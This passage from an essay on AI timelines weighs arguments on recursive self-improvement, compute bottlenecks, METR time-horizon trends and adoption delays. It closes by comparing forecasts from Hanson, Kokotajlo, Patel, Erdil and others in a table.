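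A working seed therefore need not arrive soon or take off suddenly. Somebody could build one in 2060 that finishes in 40 months, or build one in 2027 whose rounds grow longer, so that it becomes comparable to a human in 2053. Yudkowsky argued mainly about $S$, the time after a seed exists, and a person could accept his whole argument and still expect $W$ to be several decades.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two questions that forecasters often treat as one: whether AI will soon automate all of AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people. Davidson took METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace as strong evidence that the first will happen, but only moderate evidence for the second. He describes the acceleration as a loop with three steps. More capable AI does more research labour, more labour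 adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Weakness at any step makes each round take longer. Davidson thinks recent progress shows the labour step to be much stronger than he had believed and the other two somewhat stronger, but that the whole loop "could go either way". Even without lasting acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster.

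### Chips for experiments

Automated researchers need computing power to run themselves and their experiments. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so the earlier formula for doublings applies. If each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as long, as in the 40-month example. If it needs more than twice as much, it takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson argued, based on past progress in software, that acceleration was a serious possibility.

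That calculation assumes that more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two models, researchers and computing could largely replace each other, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, research needed both.

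The difference is enormous once AI can supply labour cheaply. Let $L$ be research labour and $C$ computing for experiments, each equal to 1 today. If they replace each other perfectly, we can write total effort as $(C + L)/2$, so a thousandfold increase in labour gives about 500 times as much effort. If research needs both, a reasonable formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2C} + \frac{1}{2L}}$$

With $C = 1$ and $L = 1{,}000$, this comes to just under 2, and adding more labour cannot raise it past 2. The limit is 2 because the two inputs have equal weight, and other weights would change it.

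Davidson's 2026 post replies to the strongest version of this argument, on which faster growth in labour makes almost no difference unless computing also grows faster. At Anthropic, labour grew faster and computing did not, yet progress sped up. Davidson still thinks it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later. The earlier calculation from METR's figures put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7. If $R$ has risen from 1 to 1.7, the formula implies that labour has grown nearly sixfold. Unlimited further labour would then raise $R$ by only another 18%, even though the company would look much like one at the start of an explosion.

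A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might also never discover methods that work only in very large training runs. METR found no approaching bottleneck, which Davidson counts as evidence against this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relies more heavily on that finding and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive partly because the limit in the formula would not show up in the trend until progress was close to it.

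### Practice, trials and adoption

More chips would not help with knowledge that nobody has recorded. Reed thinks most valuable skills depend on such knowledge, and compares training on today's text with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed also cites a company that sells training environments and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. Reed asks whether developers expect to go on solving week-long problems "all the way into the singularity". For timelines, the time these environments take matters more than their cost. If Reed is right, AI has to spend time in each kind of work before it can do that work well.

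Companies can deploy AI in many fields at once. If customer service takes six months to learn, tax advice takes a full tax year and a type of drug trial takes five years, then learning all three takes five years, not six and a half. Reed's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an isolated data centre could produce expertise in every field within weeks, but weaker reason to expect a delay of many decades, since few kinds of work take that long to show results. Some companies may refuse to share their data, and Reed suggests that AI developers might then take over whole lines of business themselves.

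In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that several good measures already exist, such as error on text the model has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that machine-learning researchers without expertise in other fields produced most of the improvement in pretraining data, so automated researchers might improve a model in every field at once. But developers still hire lawyers and accountants for the later stages of training. How quickly a model learns a new game would be a better measure of whether training it still requires such experts.

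Adoption can add another delay after the machine exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to study whether regulators could safely make trials faster. Their argument is about when AI changes medicine, which could be long after an AI knows as much medicine as a doctor. If Reed is right that AI must learn from being used, slow adoption would also delay the AI's acquiring that knowledge.

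### METR's time horizons

Among forecasters who expect general learning to succeed, the most common method is to extend METR's graph of time horizons. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in minutes, and it may fail at something a person does quickly.

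The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with answers that can be checked, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, it would have to double

$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{27} \approx 6.2 \text{ times}$$

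At the current pace, reaching 2,000 hours takes 22 months, until about September 2028. If each doubling took seven months instead, it would take until mid-2030. The 2,000-hour mark is arbitrary, but a model that could reliably do a year of a researcher's work would be much closer to a seed AI than anything that exists now.

Errors in the horizons hardly affect such a date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks on which METR had timed only a few people. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move the date by about four months, because 2.3 is little more than one doubling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The one bias the reanalysis could not test might matter more, because the trend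 itself could be wrong if METR tended to time stronger people on the harder tasks.

Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may also not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the 2-to-30-minute range can make past progress look faster than it was. Outside that range, the usual assumption that equal multiples add equal difficulty fits fairly well.

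The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated figures from a general index of ability instead of METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A constant gap of 33 times would also put real work only 18 months behind, because it is about five doublings. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it.

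METR has begun to test AI models on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Within a year, however, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and may not be general. Extrapolating from METR's main graph therefore assumes either that skill at checkable work carries over to other work or that models improve at other work at a similar rate.

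### Where forecasts stand

Most recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, even those of people who expected it to be rapid. In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

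Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on institutions.

A forecast can also look worse after two months than after ten. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the guess much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

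The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario allowed 33 months to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 51 months, until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing and staff would cause further delay, before accounting for any help from AI.

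In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could invent that ability. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks that today's models learn poorly on the job, but he now compares AI research to the parts of mathematics where AI has done best. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI developers mainly want methods that work, and they can test a method without a theory of why it works.

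The comparison is weaker for methods that can be shown to work only through long, expensive training runs. Kapoor and colleagues also report that when leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Patel could reply that developers want better models, not publishable papers, though both depend on choosing good experiments.

Erdil expects a longer wait because he doubts that research with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data can keep speeding itself up for long. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027, and that its need for huge amounts of data will then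 "melt away". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, another AI researcher, is less confident of an early date than Kokotajlo but still gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption about encoding or self-improvement |
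|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012 | At least a century | Each field advances separately, at a steady pace |
| METR's trend, extended | Year-long tasks around 2028 | General learning continues to improve at the present rate, including on work that is hard to check |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence before 2029, more likely than not | Automated research speeds itself up and removes the need for so much data |
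| Patel | Best experts in every field matched by 2030 | AI research is checkable enough to automate, and the gains spread to other fields |
| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | A loop that runs on software alone probably fizzles, so chips and data have to grow too |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Society changes more slowly than AI does | Open-ended work lags behind checkable work, and organisations take time to adapt |

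Nobody in the lower rows expects people to write down each field's knowledge by hand. Erdil is the most cautious of those who name a date, but his date is still centuries earlier than Hanson's method implied. He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the loop will strengthen or fade as AI takes over more of the research, and 2027 should provide some evidence. Besides the laundry, Erdil expects AI that can beat any of the tens of thousands of video games sold on Steam. If developers manage this only by training on each game, they will still be adding skills one at a time, but a model that can beat a game released after its training ended will have learned something that nobody prepared it for.
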